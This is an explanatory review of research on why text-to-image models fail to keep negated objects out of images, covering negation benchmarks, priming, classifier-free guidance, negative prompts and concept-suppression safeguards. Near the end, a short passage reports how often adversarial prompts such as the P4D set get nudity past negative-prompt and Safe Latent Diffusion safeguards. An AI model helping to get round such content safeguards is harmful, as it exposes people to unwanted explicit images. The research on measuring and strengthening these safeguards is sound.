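*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* uses a benchmark called T2I-NSI, which contains 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 objects, all written by a language model. Some prompts negate with a separate word ("no streetlights"), some with a prefix or suffix ("an unlit lamp"), and some with an opposite ("dirty" for "clean"). The researchers generated images for about 152,000 of the pairs with three open models, and for smaller sets with three commercial systems.

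Three vision models then score each image from 0 to 1 for confidence that it contains the target. CLIP compares the image with a description, InstructBLIP answers a question about it, and GroundingDINO tries to detect the object. The models always receive a positive description such as "lit lamp", even when the image prompt was "unlit lamp", because vision models have trouble with negation too. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, found that 20 such models did much worse on negated questions than on the originals.

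The benchmark takes the median of the three confidences and computes

NSI = *R*⁺ − *R*⁻

where *R*⁺ is the median for the image from the positive prompt and *R*⁻ the median for the image from the negated prompt. The overall score is an average over all pairs that gives less weight to those where the judges disagree. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
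| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2 (klein-9B) | 151,970 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 |
| Midjourney v7 (only prompts with a separate negation word) | 228 | 0.027 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 |

The researchers had tested the commercial systems and the open models on different prompts, so they also ran the open models on the commercial systems' prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open models' average.

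The models almost never inverted a negation by drawing the target only when the prompt forbade it. The benchmark counts a pair as inverted if the target scores at most 0.3 under the positive prompt and at least 0.7 under the negated one. Only five of about 456,000 results from the open models met this definition, but few could have, because the target scored below 0.3 under the positive prompt in only about 0.6% of pairs. By a looser standard, the target scored more than 0.1 higher under the negated prompt in 4.2 to 8.3% of pairs. Human judges found 3 inversions in 600 results, which is better evidence that inversion is rare.

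The same human study, with nine annotators, gives the clearest evidence of under-suppression. The target was still visible in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 made from negated prompts.

### Why a score of 0.09 is hard to interpret

A score of 0.09 does not mean that the model removed the target 9% of the time. CLIP's confidence mostly stays between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture shows. Between the two images in a pair, CLIP's confidence differs on average by at most 0.004, and the object detector's by at most 0.011. Most of the measured difference comes from InstructBLIP, but taking the median across judges limits how much any one of them can change the score.

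As a made-up example, suppose CLIP, InstructBLIP and the detector give 0.61, 0.95 and 0.50 for the positive image, and 0.60, 0.05 and 0.50 for the negated one. The median falls from 0.61 to 0.50, so the pair scores only 0.11, even though InstructBLIP's confidence in the target fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The benchmark also sorts the pairs into classes, such as "success" and "always present", by applying fixed thresholds to these scores. Its labels matched the human ones in 42% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the mismatches were results where people judged the target to be present in both images. There were 359 of these among the 600 results, and the benchmark put 283 of them in a leftover class because their scores did not clearly fit any other. It also undercounts successes, labelling 0.5% of results as successes,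 compared with 6.2% in the human judgements.

The 87.3% figure is close to the benchmark's own 85.3%, but the match depends on the threshold. In both, the target counts as gone when its score is below 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose after looking at the data. With the original threshold of 0.3, people counted the target as gone in 8.2% of cases and the benchmark in 1.0%. Under either threshold, people saw the target in most images that were supposed to exclude it. The human study included no commercial systems.

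### Changing only whether a statement is negated

A prompt such as "a red cup with no spoon" is harder than "a red cup" partly because it mentions a second object. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of negation by keeping the number of objects and statements fixed and changing only whether each statement is positive or negated. "A red cup" becomes "a non-red cup", and "the backpack is above the parking meter" becomes "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every object still has to appear, so a model can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup.

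The 4,800 prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of relation between objects, with up to two positive and two negated statements in each prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven configurations of image models and generated four images per prompt, 211,200 in all. Their scoring program detects the objects and then checks each statement separately. On 600 images, it agreed with the majority of three annotators at a kappa of 0.72. They also tried eight vision-language models as judges, and all eight matched human judgments less closely when the questions about negated statements included the negation.

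Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. The table shows seven of the eleven. The last column adds the two percentages and is not part of the published results.

| Configuration | Positive statement | Negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7% |
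| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7% | 44.3% | 80.0% |

The drop was largest for colour, where average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. For statements about whether two objects are near each other, it fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%. For statements about which object is in front, accuracy rose slightly with negation, largely because the program passes a negated statement when it can't determine which object is closer.

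Of the statements that failed, 41.5% were negated statements where the image showed what the prompt forbade. The other failures were mainly missing objects, extra objects and positive statements that the image did not satisfy. The benchmark's counts imply that the models violated about 49% of all negated statements (116,000 of 237,600).

### How a weak model can look good at negation

Janus-Pro-7B scores highest on negated statements, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, beats several much newer ones. Neither result shows that the model handles negation well. As with the language models Jang and colleagues tested, if a model ignores negation, the better it is at positive prompts, the worse it does on negated ones. For example, a model that often fails to draw a red cup when asked will often satisfy "a non-red cup" by accident.

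The sum of the two scores is more informative. If negation has no effect on a model that always draws the right objects, its scores add up to about 100%, and missing or extra objects lower the total. A total well above 100% therefore shows that the negation had some effect. By this measure, FLUX.2-dev responds to negation more clearly than Janus-Pro-7B, even though FLUX.2-dev scores 12 points lower on negated statements. FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image show little evidence of any effect. The 80% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is uninformative because the model often gets the objects wrong.

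Elfatairy and colleagues note that a control prompt that doesn't mention the colour or relation would distinguish obeying a negation from satisfying it by luck, but they leave this for future work. Their results show that the forbidden property appears too often (under-suppression), but without that control they don't show that naming the property made it more likely to appear (priming).

The colour results suggest priming, though. Of the images for negated colour prompts, 68.7% failed. At most 15% of the images for the matching positive prompts failed for any reason, so missing or extra objects can explain only some of these failures, and more than half of the images must have shown the forbidden colour. The benchmark uses its ten colours about equally often, so a model whose colours didn't depend on the prompt would use the forbidden one in roughly a tenth of images. That baseline could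 be higher, because a language model picked plausible colours for each object, but it would have to be above a half to rule out priming.

### What the text encoder does with "no"

The text encoder may be part of the problem. In many generators it comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so CLIP got little training on text about what is absent.

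*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tests encoders of this kind with a benchmark called NegBench. In one task, the model searches for pictures that contain one thing and lack another. In the other, it must choose the correct description of a picture from options that differ only in which things they list as present or absent. According to the summary in *Bi-MCQ* (2026), leading models did little better than chance and strongly tended to treat things described as absent as present.

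*Do not think about pink elephant!* combines an abstract word and a concrete one in phrases of the form "love not cat", and compares CLIP's encoding of each phrase with simple combinations of the encodings of the two words. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The phrase had an average similarity of 0.79 with "love" plus "cat" and 0.27 with "love" minus "cat". The paper concludes that the encoder adds the unwanted concept when it should remove it. However, the comparison is biased towards addition, because CLIP's encodings of different texts tend to have a lot in common, and subtracting one from another cancels what they share.

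Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognise negation, but overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. That gain could be due to chance, which moves these scores by about 0.7 points in either direction. The two runs also used different guidance scales, a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture, so Elfatairy and colleagues call the result suggestive and not a causal test of the encoder. They suspect that the image network has to learn to use the difference between "red" and "not red", because it was trained with an encoder that barely captured that difference.

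Editing the encoding of each prompt has had larger effects. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that "a bakery without bread" fails because the encoding of "bakery" is already associated with bread, so removing the word "bread" is not enough. In their method, a language model writes descriptions of the scene with and without the unwanted object. The method then finds the main direction in each set's encodings, keeps the part of the prompt's encoding that fits the descriptions without the object, and removes the part that fits the descriptions with it.

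For FLUX.1, this raised the average score on an automatic question-answering test from 0.66 to 0.84, and the score for prompts with "without" from 0.25 to 0.67. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 0.46 to 0.60. These results show that the picture depends heavily on the encoding, but they don't show that the models learned to process "without". The extra descriptions also describe what a bakery without bread looks like, which the original prompt does not.

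### The pink elephant study

*Do not think about pink elephant!* claims that forbidding an object can make an image model much more likely to draw it. In the main experiment, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts of the form "draw despair without cat", each pairing an abstract word with an unrelated object. They checked the images by hand and found the forbidden object in 75.5% of cases.

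Adding a definition of the abstract word to the prompt reduced the rate to 65.1%. Naming another object to draw instead, as in "draw despair, include a shoe, instead of a cat", reduced it to 51.8%. Giving the model something else to draw therefore seems to help even when the prompt still names the unwanted object.

The researchers never counted how many cats appear when the prompt is just "draw despair". Their figures therefore show that telling the model to leave out a cat often fails, but not whether mentioning the cat makes one more likely to appear, as the priming claim holds. That claim is plausible, because it is unlikely that three in four pictures of despair would contain a cat if the prompt didn't mention one.

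*Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) gives similar examples for artistic styles and cartoon characters. When the researchers asked a version of Stable Diffusion XL for an image that does not rely on anything associated with Van Gogh, the image was still in his style. But the prompt described nothing else to draw, so the painter's name was almost the only guidance the model had.

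### Comparing the prohibition with no mention at all

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, include a true omission baseline. They collected 200 prompts for which FLUX-dev often adds something nobody asked for, such as a bathtub in a picture of "a bathroom". They then generated images with the original prompt and with "without" and the name of the unwanted thing added at the end. The table shows how often it appeared:

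| Model | Not mentioned | "Without" added |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 85.6% | 96.1% |
| FLUX-schnell | 75.5% | 95.9% |

The prohibition made the unwanted object more common in both models' images, which is priming. The increase is large given that Ko and colleagues deliberately chose objects that appear most of the time anyway, which left little room for an increase. An automatic judge decided whether each object was visible, and it agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 120 images. Its errors would explain the increase only if they were much more common for one kind of prompt than for the other. Ko and colleagues did not test an unrelated prohibition, so their results don't show whether naming the bathtub after "without" has more effect than naming any other object.

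In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite kind of target, one that would hardly ever appear unasked. One of their 200 negated prompts asks for a bathroom with sinks and mirrors and "no horse anywhere in the scene". For comparison, they replaced the target with a blank ("no ____ anywhere in the scene"). This is close to an omission baseline, but it keeps the word "no", which helps separate the effect of naming the horse from the effect of the negation. Claude Opus 5 judged the images, and its labels for this kind of prompt all matched the human labels in a test sample.

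| Model | Target forbidden | Target replaced by a blank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% |
| Nano Banana (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image) | 12% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% |

All five open models show strong priming. Their images almost never include horses when the prompt doesn't mention them, but a third to two thirds do when the prompt forbids them. GPT-Image-1.5 shows no priming, and the increases for Ideogram and Nano Banana are too small to be certain.

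The open image models therefore behave differently from Qwen2.5 in Rana's experiment. Qwen2.5 used words it was likely to say much less often when they were banned, and priming was mostly confined to a small group of unlikely words. In the image models, prohibited objects appeared more often, whether they were objects that usually appear or ones that almost never do.

GPT-Image-1.5's score also depends heavily on the choice of prompts and scoring. The same model scored only 0.09 out of 1 on T2I-NSI. That benchmark's compressed scale explains some of the difference, but its prompts are also harder. Many forbid a property or a relation, and others forbid what would naturally be the main subject. For example, one prompt describes a rural highway and says there is not an ambulance on the road.

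Real requests are harder for the commercial systems too. Huang and colleagues took 62 negated prompts from public collections of prompts that people had written for image generators. GPT-Image-1.5 drew the unwanted thing in 28% of cases, Nano Banana in 38% and Ideogram in 55%, while the open models did so in 67 to 72%. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the same things appear when the prompt doesn't mention them, so we can't tell how much of this is priming and how much would have happened anyway.

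### Mentioning something without asking for it

Negation may not be the main cause of these failures. Huang and colleagues also tested comparisons such as "His vest is as green as a cucumber", and one model drew an actual cucumber. Depending on the model, 32 to 62% of the images for such prompts showed the object of the comparison in a way the prompt didn't call for. When a blank replaced the object's name, at most 9% did. They chose these prompts because an image model had already failed on them, so the rates overstate how common the problem is. But the results show that naming an object can make it appear even when the prompt contains no negation.

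To see how the models process such words, Huang and colleagues rewrote each prompt so that the object belonged in the image, for example "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber", and measured attention inside three open models. The object's name received 83 to 90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the rewritten one. Words such as "no", "like" and "hidden", which signal that the object need not be visible, received only 60 to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word.

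Images were also more likely to show the object when its name received a larger share of the models' attention. This fits the idea that mentioning an object has almost the same effect as requesting it, but the object's appearance could also be what draws the attention. Once part of a picture begins to look like a cucumber, the model may give more attention to the word "cucumber" in that part.

### Removing the word from the prompt

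Some commercial services have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, which may explain much of their advantage. Huang and colleagues tested two such rewriters with the five open models. Ideogram's rewriter usually removes the forbidden object from the prompt, and with its rewrites of the negated prompts, the object appeared in at most 11% of images. Qwen's usually names the object and describes it as absent. With those prompts, Qwen-Image drew the forbidden object in 81% of images, up from 64% with the original wording.

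In one example from *Do not think about pink elephant!*, a language model expanded "draw love, without white bear" into a long description for DALL-E 3 that included "without using any representations of white bears". The resulting picture contained a white bear.

Leaving out the word "horse" works well for keeping a horse out of a picture of a bathroom, because the model is unlikely to draw one otherwise. Leaving out "bathtub" is not enough, because a bathtub is likely to appear even if the prompt doesn't mention it. A user who wants a bathroom without one has to describe something else in its place, edit the finished picture, or use a method that steers the model away from bathtubs, such as a separate negative prompt.

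## The negative prompt in Stable Diffusion

A separate negative prompt keeps things out of pictures far better than the word "without" does. Ko and colleagues tested 200 prompts on FLUX-dev, such as "a bathroom" with "bathtub" as the negative prompt. The unwanted thing appeared in 28.9% of images with the negative prompt, compared with 85.6% with no exclusion and 96.1% with "without". However, the negative prompt also made the pictures worse. In two examples from Stable Diffusion 2, a negative prompt produced the object it named, but only when researchers switched it off after the first few steps.

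### Classifier-free guidance

The negative prompt grew out of a technique for making pictures match their descriptions more closely. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained a diffusion model on pictures labelled by subject, such as a breed of dog, and deleted the label from a random share of the examples. The same network therefore learned to estimate the noise in a picture with or without a label. Deleting 10 or 20% of the labels worked better than deleting half.

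To make a new picture, the program computes both estimates at every step and combines them:

*ε̂* = (1 + *w*) · *ε*(*x*, description) − *w* · *ε*(*x*, no description)

Here *x* is the noisy picture and *w* is the guidance strength. With *w* = 0, the program uses only the first estimate. As *w* grows, the program exaggerates the difference the description makes.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a classifier could judge how likely a picture *x* is to fit a description *c*. That probability, *P*(*c* | *x*), is proportional to *P*(*x* | *c*) / *P*(*x*). Guidance favours pictures that clearly fit the description, so it aims for a probability proportional to

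*P*(*x* | *c*) · *P*(*c* | *x*)^*w* ∝ *P*(*x* | *c*)^(1 + *w*) / *P*(*x*)^*w*

The logarithm of the right-hand side is (1 + *w*) log *P*(*x* | *c*) − *w* log *P*(*x*). A diffusion model's noise estimate is approximately the scaled slope of such a log-probability, so the same two weights apply to the noise estimates. This argument is only a motivation, because a real network's estimates need not correspond to any classifier.

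Stronger guidance made each picture clearer but reduced the variety among them, and at *w* = 3 the colours looked saturated. Ho and Salimans also noted that the subtracted term makes something less likely, and suggested that this might have other uses.

The negative prompt is one of them. The program replaces the missing description with a description of the unwanted thing:

*ε̂* = (1 + *w*) · *ε*(*x*, positive prompt) − *w* · *ε*(*x*, negative prompt)

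By the same reasoning, the program now favours pictures that are much more typical of "a desk" than of "a lamp". The text encoder doesn't have to process "without". But a picture can score well by being extremely unlike a lamp, even if it is a slightly odd picture of a desk. The negative prompt also has no effect when guidance is off, as in some fast models that run with *w* = 0.

### An example with one number

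Each prediction is a long list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show what the subtraction does. Suppose we look only at the direction "glasses", where 1 means that a prediction pushes the picture towards glasses and 0 means that it doesn't. With *w* = 7, the combined push is 8 times the positive prediction minus 7 times the negative one. The values are invented:

| Prediction under the positive prompt | Subtracted prediction | Combined push towards glasses |
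|---|---|---|
| 1 (calls for glasses) | 0 (empty prompt) | 8 |
| 1 (calls for glasses) | 1 (negative prompt "glasses") | 1 |
| 0 (doesn't call for glasses) | 0 (empty prompt) | 0 |
| 0 (doesn't call for glasses) | 1 (negative prompt "glasses") | −7 |

If the positive prompt calls for glasses, a matching negative prediction cuts the push toward glasses from 8 to 1, which is the push the picture would have had with no guidance. To cancel the push completely, the negative prediction would have to be about 14% larger than the positive one.

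If the positive prompt doesn't call for glasses, the negative prompt has nothing to cancel and produces a push of −7. Training on noisy versions of real pictures doesn't prepare the network for this, because a picture without glasses is not the same as a picture pushed seven units away from glasses. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes that a negative prompt can disrupt a picture even when the unwanted content is absent.

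The numbers also change during a run because the network makes new predictions from the current picture at each step, so a negative prompt might have no effect at first and a strong effect later.

### When the negative prompt takes effect

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this timing in Stable Diffusion 2 by tracking cross-attention to individual words over the 30 steps used to make each picture. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt for a picture of a woman, attention to the word settled on her face within the first four steps, but this took until the eighth step when the word was in the negative prompt.

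Ban and colleagues use the term "delayed effect" for the way a negative prompt starts to work only after the positive prompt has formed the relevant part of the picture. Stable Diffusion computes the positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy picture and combines them only when it subtracts one from the other. The negative prompt "glasses" doesn't mention a woman, so the network can't place the glasses on her face until the positive prompt has added a face to the picture.

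To measure the delay, the researchers divided the strength of attention to the negative word by that to the most closely related word in the positive prompt, such as "woman". They averaged this ratio over 10 pairs of prompts and 10 seeds. For nouns, it started near 1, peaked at about step 5 and then fell, which they attribute to the object disappearing from the picture. For adjectives such as "rusty", it started below 1 and levelled off at about step 10. An adjective needs something to describe, so a coin, for example, has to take shape before the network can locate the rust on it.

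Attention alone doesn't prove that the negative prompt changes the picture at those steps. A better test is to switch it on at different steps and count how many it needs to remove the object. In one example, a negative prompt started at step 1 needed about 10 steps, while one started at step 6 needed only about 4. Both had to stay on until about step 9 or 10, so the first five steps contributed very little. Starting the negative prompt at about step 11 or later no longer removed the object.

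### Deletion by neutralisation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling it. The negative prediction must first describe the same object in the same place as the positive prediction. Subtracting it then removes most of the push towards the object, as in the second row of the table.

This would explain why late attention leads to failure. In one successful removal, attention to a potted plant in the negative prompt reached the plant's position between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it didn't reach the right corner until step 8. Until then, the push towards the plant was close to 8 instead of 1. By step 8 the plant was almost complete, so the negative prompt could only change its details.

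The paper illustrates the contrast with two successes and two failures, so it could be a coincidence. An object that is hard to remove for some other reason might also attract attention late. The experiment with different starting points supports the explanation better, because the researchers controlled the timing.

The delay also suggests leaving the negative prompt off at first. Before the object has a position, the subtraction can't remove it but can still disturb the layout of everything else. Ban and colleagues therefore applied the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They generated pictures from 1,000 captions in each of six collections, with five seeds per caption, had GPT-4V list the objects in the pictures, and then tried to remove those objects:

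| Judge | Removed, negative prompt at every step | Removed, steps 5 to 15 only | Short version resembles the original more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 65% | 88% |

The paper's caption assigns the first two columns the other way round. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's ratio of the two rates and its statement that the shorter version removes somewhat fewer objects.

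Applying the negative prompt at every step removed more objects than applying it only in the middle steps, but it also changed more of the picture. Even then, the object remained in 20 to 37% of cases, depending on the judge. This is under-suppression, but still a large improvement on the original pictures, all of which contained the object according to GPT-4V.

### Newer models and fewer steps

Ko and colleagues' results show how much the effect depends on the model. Besides checking for the unwanted thing, their automatic judge rated the quality of each image from 1 to 5:

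| Method | FLUX-dev: unwanted thing | FLUX-dev: quality | FLUX-schnell: unwanted thing | FLUX-schnell: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 85.6% | 4.73 | 75.5% | 4.48 |
| Negative prompt | 28.9% | 3.91 | 68.6% | 2.46 |
| Finished picture edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 28.3% | 4.72 | 28.4% | 4.55 |
| Orthogonal guidance | 13.1% | 4.63 | 14.8% | 4.39 |

The negative prompt removed very little and ruined the images on FLUX-schnell, a fast model that makes a picture in four steps instead of FLUX-dev's 28. Ko and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the positive and negative predictions being too far apart, which is especially harmful when there are few steps. The delayed effect may also contribute, because with only four steps, much of the picture's structure is settled before the network can locate the unwanted object in it.

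Editing the finished picture with an instruction such as "Remove bathtub" worked about as well as a negative prompt on FLUX-dev and didn't visibly reduce quality, but it took 154 seconds per image instead of 50. Editing models also learn to preserve the original layout, so they perform poorly when removing the object would require a different scene.

The last row is Ko and colleagues' own method, which addresses a flaw in plain subtraction. The signals from "a bathroom" and "bathtub" overlap, since both suggest tiles and taps, so subtracting the second also removes some of what the user wants. In an invented example, the positive signal is (1, 0) and the negative signal is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the negative signal four times gives (−1.4, −3.2), which reverses the wanted part. Dropping the shared 0.6 from the negative signal before subtracting gives (1, −3.2), which preserves the wanted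 part.

Ko and colleagues apply this correction to the output of the attention layers, not to the final noise estimates. Without the correction, the images broke down into noise before the unwanted thing was gone. When people were asked to pick the images that both lacked the unwanted thing and matched the prompt, they picked those made with the correction in 71% of cases and those made with the ordinary negative prompt in 36%.

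These prompts all concern things that FLUX-dev often draws unasked, so the results provide little evidence about the last row of the invented table, where someone uses a negative prompt against something that wouldn't have appeared anyway.

### Reverse activation

Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt can make the object it names appear, an effect they call reverse activation. They generated a picture without a negative prompt, and it contained no glasses. When they generated it again with "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses. When they kept the negative prompt on for longer, the glasses were absent again. They show a second example with the same pattern.

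The first picture is an omission baseline, so if the pattern holds generally, it is priming.

In Ban and colleagues' explanation, the model has learned that a plain blue sky and a sky with a sharply visible tower are both common in photographs, while a sky with a faint, half-formed tower is rare. They describe this as a landscape in which the two common kinds of picture are valleys and the rare kind is a ridge between them. A picture that starts as plain sky normally stays in its valley unless a prompt pushes it over the ridge to the tower.

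A negative prompt pushes away from the tower, but it can still make the tower more likely. Subtracting the shape of a tower from an even sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding it would, and the network makes its next prediction from a picture with that mark in it. According to Ban and colleagues, the model's knowledge of natural pictures then pushes the prediction under the positive prompt strongly towards the tower. They call this the inducing effect.

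While the negative prompt is on, the subtraction outweighs the new push towards glasses. Suppose the prediction for glasses under the positive prompt rises from 0 to 0.5. With the prediction under the negative prompt still at 1, the combined push is 8 × 0.5 − 7 × 1 = −3, so no glasses appear. After the third step, the program goes back to subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt. If that is 0.3, the combined push is 8 × 0.5 − 7 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the picture moves towards glasses. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a negative prompt could create a push towards glasses that takes effect only after the prompt is removed.

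This works only if the push lasts after the negative prompt is removed. Ban and colleagues say it does because noise estimates tend to keep their direction from one step to the next, which they call the momentum effect.

The pattern resembles the rebound in the white bear experiment, but Ban and colleagues explain it by subtraction and the network's tendency to turn unusual pictures into normal ones. Their explanation involves no effort or monitoring.

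#### The evidence for the explanation

Ban and colleagues tested the inducing effect with five pairs of prompts and 10 seeds per pair. They measured how far the positive prediction pointed in the direction of the negative prediction, in runs with and without the negative prompt. As they had expected, it pointed further in that direction with the negative prompt.

But the direction they used reflects more than the word "glasses". Both predictions estimate the noise in the same picture, and early in the run the picture is nearly all noise, so most of what the two predictions share is unrelated to glasses. Subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt from the prediction for "glasses" first would isolate what the word contributes. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated negative prompt would also help.

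The evidence for momentum has a similar weakness. Noise estimates from neighbouring steps had a cosine similarity of up to 0.995 during the first 25 steps. The similarity would be high whether or not a push towards glasses persisted, because each step removes only a little noise and the next estimate mostly describes the same noise.

#### How often it happens

Ban and colleagues do not report how often reverse activation occurs. They show two examples but don't say how many pictures they looked through to find them.

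This matters because small changes early in a run can alter a picture considerably. If someone changes the first three steps in a thousand pictures of people, some will gain glasses and others will lose them, whatever the negative prompt was. Two pictures that gained the object can't show that gains outnumber losses. One could test this by generating many pictures with the same seeds under three conditions: no negative prompt, "glasses" for the first three steps, and an unrelated word, such as "umbrella", for the same steps. If glasses were clearly most common in the second condition, reverse activation would be a general tendency.

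Their large removal experiment can't fill this gap because it started with objects already in the pictures, so it could record an object disappearing but not one appearing.

Even if the effect is common in Stable Diffusion 2, few users would encounter it, because a negative prompt normally stays on for the whole run, and in both examples this kept the object out. The model dates from 2022, and Ban and colleagues used only one number of steps. Two pictures are not enough to tell whether newer models, with different networks and text encoders, behave the same way.

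Later work has nevertheless taken up the idea. *VSF* (2025) describes reverse activation as an observed effect and also suggests starting the negative prompt later. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats the inducing effect as an advantage because it can push a model towards unusual designs. Other methods vary the strength of the negative prompt between steps or between parts of the picture, mainly to block unsafe images.

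### Naming the object in both prompts

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion also fail with negative prompts. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) show pictures in which Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3 draw a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear even though the negative prompt names it. They conclude that negative prompts are ineffective at removing these animals.

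However, the main prompt also named the animal. For SDXL, it described a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, then added that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". Huang and colleagues found that image models often treat such a sentence almost like a request. The researchers had therefore moved their test from the last row of the invented table to the second. The positive prompt pushed towards the elephant, and even a perfectly matching negative prompt would have left a push of 1.

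The number of steps may also have contributed. For their main experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used a version of SDXL that makes a picture in only four steps. If they used it for these examples too, the negative prompt had few steps in which to take effect, as with FLUX-schnell.

The researchers wanted to demonstrate their own method, which changes the model's activations while it runs. They compared activations on prompts that include the animal with activations on the same prompts without it, and learned a simple formula that converts the first into the second. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the conversion the program applies. Raising it made the animals less common in the pictures, although FLUX still drew some white bears and gorillas.

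The examples of failed negative prompts are selected, and the paper gives no failure rate. It also doesn't test leaving the elephant out of both prompts, which would probably have been enough.

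## Negative guidance as a safeguard against unsafe images

A company that runs an image generator may want to keep nudity and violence out of every picture, even when a user asks for them. It can add the same negative prompt to every request. The subtraction must then overcome prompts that call for nudity without altering the many pictures that would never contain any. A fixed negative prompt does neither perfectly. In the earlier invented example, the negative prompt left a push of 1 towards glasses when the user's prompt called for them and created a push of −7 when it didn't.

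### Safe Latent Diffusion

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes made inappropriate images even when the prompt mentioned nothing of the kind. Their safeguard makes an additional noise estimate at each step, under a description of unsafe content, and subtracts it with a strength that varies across the picture. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, write the strength at each point as

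strength = *λ*₀ · min(1, *s* · |*d*|) if *d* < threshold, otherwise 0

Here *d* is the estimate under the user's prompt minus the estimate under the unsafe description. The two estimates should be similar where unsafe content is forming. With a threshold of 0.04 and *s* = 100, a *d* of 0.02 gives full strength, 0.005 gives half and 0.1 gives none. The rule is only a rough test of similarity because the threshold applies to the signed difference, so a large negative *d* also gives full strength.

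The program leaves the safety term off during a warm-up period, the early steps in which Ban and colleagues later saw reverse activation. A momentum term then keeps steering the image away from unsafe content briefly if the two estimates diverge.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected I2P, a set of real-world prompts on subjects such as nudity and violence. They reported that it suppressed inappropriate content with no adverse effect on image quality. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, later got less favourable results with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a detector to count images with nudity, and measured quality on ordinary captions with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images (lower is better):

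| Safeguard | I2P images with nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 16.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 4.0% | 21.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 2.3% | 24.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 1.7% | 28.8 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 0.7% | 18.3 |

An ordinary negative prompt listing words for nudity did better than Safe Latent Diffusion on both measures. Safe Latent Diffusion targets several kinds of unsafe content, which may put it at a disadvantage in a test that counts only nudity. The top row is a baseline that doesn't name the unwanted content, and every method that named it made it much rarer.

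Adversarial prompts, which researchers design to get past safeguards, are much harder to block. On one set of them, P4D, 24% of images still contained nudity with an ordinary negative prompt, and 36% did with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting.

*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more nudity with the medium setting than with no safeguard on five of six sets of adversarial prompts. Priming would cause such an increase, but the largest was about 5 percentage points, and three of the sets are versions of the same collection. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the medium setting reduced nudity by at least 30 points on three of six sets, so there is little reason to suspect priming.

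### What remains when the two predictions agree

Jain and colleagues trace many of the failures to the formula for the negative prompt, which can also take the form

*ε̂* = *ε*(negative) + *s* · (*ε*(positive) − *ε*(negative))

with *s* = 1 + *w*. If the two predictions are the same, the bracket is zero and only the prediction for the negative prompt remains. The program then draws the very thing it should avoid. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. The distance between the two predictions was below 1 about 39% of the time for adversarial prompts and 10% of the time for ordinary ones.

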